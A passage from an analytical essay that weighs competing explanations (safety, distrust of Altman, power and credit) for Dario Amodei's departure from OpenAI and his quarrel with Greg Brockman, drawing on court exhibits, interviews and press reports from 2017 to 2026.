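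It is also unclear how the plan ended. Hagey and Jin say that people at OpenAI discussed it only briefly, whereas 龙 says that the company shelved it because Microsoft invested, which did not happen until 2019. OpenAI may have stopped discussing the plan early and then lost any reason to return to it after Microsoft invested.

The date of the email matters for the claim that Amodei didn't want Brockman in charge, because within a few months of sending it, Amodei asked Altman to promise that neither Brockman nor Sutskever would lead OpenAI. Hagey and Jin connect that request to the staff cuts of 2017. But Roose writes that both men were behind a plan Amodei considered morally repugnant, which gave Amodei another reason to object to them.

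### Altman's email to the board

The other important email of the period is Altman's to the board about Amodei's promotion in November 2019. Altman promised Amodei the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, so he assumed that both men would stay. Hagey and Jin, writing in To Vima, report nothing from the email that put Amodei above Sutskever in research. If Amodei had already asked to run all of research, as Sutskever wrote in his memo, this arrangement could have been the compromise, but that is only a guess because the memo entry has no date.

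Altman's email does not mention any request to fire Brockman, but this is weak evidence that Amodei never made one. Brockman chaired the board and would have received the email himself, so Altman had good reason to leave such a request out. The email is better evidence of what Altman and Amodei had agreed than of everything Amodei had asked for.

### What else Musk v. OpenAI has produced

Altman, Brockman and Murati could each help settle whether Amodei asked for Brockman's dismissal. Altman would have received the request, Brockman would have been its subject, and Murati may have been Sutskever's source. None of them appears to have addressed it in the exhibits or testimony made public so far, including at the 2026 trial. The lawyers had little reason to ask, since the case concerned Musk's dispute with OpenAI. When Eddy asked Sutskever about Amodei's conditions, Sutskever's lawyer objected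 that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time.

Sutskever testified that he had written a second, similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board, and that his lawyers had a copy. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo complained that nobody had given it to his side and said he would take the matter to court. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's team had known about the memo and never asked for it. Farrow and Marantz also mention it in the passage that Pixel Envy quotes, but nobody appears to have published it. The memo could show whether Sutskever, who had run the laboratory with Brockman, came to share any of Amodei's objections to Brockman.

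## What the participants have said in public

Dario Amodei has explained in several interviews why he left OpenAI. Journalists' early summaries focused on OpenAI's products and the pace of commercialisation, while his own later answers are about the character of the people in charge. He discussed the split in a 2025 magazine profile and a June 2026 Bloomberg interview but did not mention Brockman in either, so he neither confirmed nor denied there that he had tried to limit Brockman's role or remove him.

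### Amodei's explanations before 2026

In July 2023, Jeremy Kahn interviewed Amodei at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference about the concerns that had led him to start Anthropic. Fortune (2023) published the conversation that September and summed up his reason as a wish to build "a more trusted model". The phrase is Fortune's and refers to trust in a product. In November, during the crisis over Altman's firing, The Information wrote that Amodei and others had left because they thought OpenAI was commercialising too quickly.

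Amodei was blunter about the leaders in July 2025, when Alex Kantrowitz profiled him for Big Technology. "The leaders of a company, they have to be trustworthy people," he said. He said that anyone who works for a person with insincere motives is "just contributing to something bad", however much they advance the technology. The podcast version premiered on July 30, according to The Singju Post (2025). The Decoder reported that Amodei had left OpenAI because he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity.

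Kantrowitz also reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing power for GPT-3, but that other people decided when to release models, how to deploy them, how the company presented itself and how it handled personnel. Amodei said many of those things "are not things that you control just by training the models". Personnel decisions would include Brockman's position, but Amodei was speaking generally.

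### The June 2026 interview

Bloomberg's programme *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (June 10, 2026) contains a shortened version of Dario Amodei's answer about leaving OpenAI. The full answer is in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, which Bloomberg released a week later.

The interviewer, Emily Chang, asked Amodei what had really happened and what he had disagreed with OpenAI about. He said that anyone building powerful technology faces hard decisions, so there are many valid disagreements to have about safety. "We certainly had some of those disagreements with them," he said, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave." He pointed out that people at Anthropic disagree with him and with one another. He said it becomes "very hard to continue to work with a company" when you feel that its people are dishonest and that their values differ from the ones they profess,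 and when you see "disturbing patterns of behavior". He saw no point in arguing with someone he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share.

Viral posts turned this into a statement that safety was not the reason Amodei left. *Dario Amodei Reveals Trust Issues Behind Departure from OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) repeated this version as news on June 11, reporting that he left because he had lost trust in Altman "rather than the previously cited safety disagreements". Business Today (2026) covered the same interview on June 23 and reported that he left over concerns about safety and governance.

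Amodei said that there were disagreements over safety, but that he would not have left over those alone. The viral reading is wrong because it leaves out the word "alone". His distrust of OpenAI's leaders was probably also partly about safety, since OpenAI said it cared about safety and he thought its leaders' values were not what they claimed. Bloomberg's shortened version may have encouraged the mistake by cutting his remark about disagreements at Anthropic. That remark makes it clearer that he thinks colleagues can disagree over safety and still work together.

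The posts were right that Amodei gave distrust more weight than safety in explaining why he left, which "they left over safety" fails to convey. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was more accurate in February, saying that he left "partly" over safety. The distrust explanation was not new, though, because Amodei had already given it in 2025.

Amodei named nobody in his answer. He probably had Altman most in mind. A few months earlier, he had told Anthropic's staff in a Slack post that OpenAI's conduct suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman", as Hagey and Jin report in To Vima. He could also have meant Brockman, because he moved between "someone", "they" and "the company". Of the four claims, his answer comes closest to the one about refusing to work with Brockman, but finding it hard to work with a company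 is different from setting a condition about one colleague.

Earlier in the interview, Chang asked Amodei what he and his housemates had been debating in 2016, the year he and Brockman disagreed about how much to tell the public about AI. Amodei talked only about advising Karnofsky's philanthropy on biology, and said he was a biological scientist at the time. According to Big Technology, he had joined the Chinese company Baidu in November 2014 to work on AI and later moved to Google, so he may have been thinking of an earlier period.

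### Brockman and Altman

In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman talks at length about his career but never mentions Amodei or the split. The conversation goes from OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit to the launch of ChatGPT, with little about the years when the two men quarrelled. The interviewer didn't ask about Amodei, so the interview doesn't show that Brockman avoided the subject.

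Asked about the crisis of November 2023, Brockman said there were "interpersonal tensions that had built up" and that OpenAI had not dealt with them early enough. He then described ordinary office troubles, such as someone being upset because a colleague left them out of a meeting. He was describing daily work in general, though the example sounds a little like Amodei's anger over the Obama meeting.

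Brockman has also said that he ran a weekly reading group at Stripe about AI safety and the long-term future of the technology. He argued that a small number of laboratories should not keep powerful AI capabilities locked up forever, which fits the position Hagey and Jin attribute to him in the 2016 argument. These remarks are relevant to the safety explanation because someone could disagree strongly with Amodei about secrecy and still take the dangers of AI seriously.

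Brockman disputes the "money and power" remark, and he gave The New Yorker his version of the resignation pledge. Neither comment settles whether Altman promised Amodei that Brockman would not be in charge.

Altman, who would have heard Amodei's demands himself, has commented on other parts of the quarrel. He told The New Yorker that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior" in the conference-room confrontation. He does not remember the dispute over Microsoft's power to block a purchase of OpenAI, according to 量子位's summary of Kevin Roose's Atlantic article. The narrator of Bloomberg's programme quotes him as saying of Anthropic, despite their differences, "I mostly trust them as a company".

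### Other witnesses and refusals to comment

Daniela Amodei told Bloomberg in the June 10 programme that she and her brother had "always really wanted to do something big together". That reason for starting a company is unrelated to Brockman or safety, but she didn't offer it as an explanation of the split. When Chang asked about leaving OpenAI, the programme aired Dario's answer. Daniela could confirm or deny first-hand whether she told Brockman he couldn't join the language project.

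Radford could say whether he objected to working with Brockman. Hagey and Jin do not quote him on it.

Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI and left with Amodei, has spoken more openly about the atmosphere there. He told Big Technology that the group spent half its time working and the other half trying to convince people of its views. His comment supports the idea that two camps disagreed for a long time, but he did not identify Brockman as the cause in it.

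Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives. Hagey and Jin's article in To Vima contains no comment from either company, or from the Amodeis, Brockman, Altman or Radford, and does not say whether the reporters asked for one, so the lack of a denial there is poor evidence that the account is right. The non-disparagement agreement may also have kept some people quiet, although by 2026 it was evidently not stopping Amodei from calling his former colleagues dishonest.

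### Three explanations of the split

Evidence from before the split supports the safety explanation. According to 量子位, Amodei wrote to colleagues in 2019 that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, until his colleague Jared Kaplan asked why he didn't start his own company. The two sides also disagreed over individual customers. In 2020, Altman wanted to give the musician Kanye West early access to GPT-3, but Clark objected, and the invitation did not go ahead.

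A second explanation is that Amodei no longer believed what Altman told him. His notes, his complaints about the Microsoft negotiations and his recent interviews support this. A person who had spoken to Amodei told Roose that Amodei thought people without integrity were running OpenAI. According to 龙's summary, this person also said that there was a new crisis every day and that Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours unless Amodei lost his temper. This account is secondhand and sympathetic to Amodei.

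Hagey and Jin also describe a struggle over power and credit. According to The Decoder's summary, their article contains plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also describes personal slights and power struggles, especially between Brockman and Amodei. Some people at OpenAI believe that Amodei used safety to gain control. According to 量子位, a former colleague told Roose that Amodei often presented his own opinions as the safer and more moral ones, so anyone who disagreed seemed not to care about safety.

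All three explanations can be true. Amodei wanted a safety team under his own leadership to have a veto over new products. That veto would serve safety, would matter most to someone who didn't trust the executives to keep their promises, and would have given Amodei a good deal of power. People who emphasise different motives may therefore be describing the same demand.

It is also unclear whether the quarrel with Brockman was personal or about safety. Hagey and Jin give no safety reason for keeping him off the language project, but 量子位 says that Daniela Amodei repeatedly clashed with Brockman and Mira Murati over safety. If she thought Brockman was careless about safety, she and her brother could have had both personal and safety reasons to keep him away from the models. The people who left may also have had different reasons for leaving. Clark fought over who should get access to GPT-3,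 while Dario Amodei also had grievances about promotion and publicity.

### What each side gains from its version

Anthropic has an interest in the safety explanation because it sells itself as the responsible AI company. Hagey and Jin report that people inside the company call this brand strategy the "healthy alternative". It would be awkward for Anthropic if customers believed its founders had left mainly because one of them wanted more credit. An account in which Altman was dishonest also suits Amodei better than one in which he simply couldn't get along with Brockman.

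OpenAI benefits if Amodei appears to have wanted control. When Big Technology reported that some people at OpenAI had seen his interest in safety as a desire for control, an OpenAI spokesperson said that AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it’s too risky for anyone but themselves". The spokesperson added that OpenAI's decisions about partnerships, releases and funding had become standard in the industry, including at Anthropic. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's later conduct but weak evidence about Amodei's motives in 2020. He could have sincerely objected to those decisions then and made similar ones once he had a company to fund.

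Altman and Brockman have personal interests separate from the company's. In an account centred on Amodei and Brockman, Altman appears caught between two difficult colleagues, while in Amodei's notes Altman is the main cause of the split. Brockman has reason to dispute any version in which colleagues wouldn't work with him or the staff had lost faith in him.

Both companies also had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later, hoping for a valuation of around $1 trillion. Reuters reports that each wanted to list first, partly to establish its chief executive as the leading voice in AI. Bloomberg broadcast Amodei's remarks about trust on June 10, while both companies were preparing to list. Anthropic had gone public by late November, according to Fortune's *Anthropic* page, so its founders' reputations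 now affect the price of shares they own.

The hostility has also grown. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei told colleagues Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political committee was "evil". *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei called some of Altman's comments "straight up lies", and quotes Altman calling an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". People this angry may remember old arguments as worse, or more one-sided, than they were. But Amodei's objections to Brockman predate the donation, since he criticised Brockman's fundraising idea by email in 2017.

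### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Messages from 2019 and 2020 would be more useful than further interviews. According to 量子位, the group preparing to leave in 2020 had a private Slack channel called "BATNA". The name is a negotiating term for the best alternative if talks fail, so its members may have discussed what OpenAI would have to offer to keep them. Some later messages may be gone, because an Anthropic communications executive reportedly reminded Amodei during the 2023 crisis to delete internal messages in which he had called Altman and OpenAI evil. 量子位 does not say whether he deleted them.

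A written list of Amodei's final conditions and OpenAI's replies would best show how much his quarrel with Brockman mattered. If he would have stayed with a safety veto and Brockman still in his job, the quarrel was probably secondary. If he would have given up the veto in return for Brockman's departure, it mattered much more. If he would have refused both offers while Altman was chief executive, distrust of Altman would be the better explanation for his leaving. Notes from the staff meeting about the language project could also show whether his "numerous reasons" for excluding Brockman included safety.
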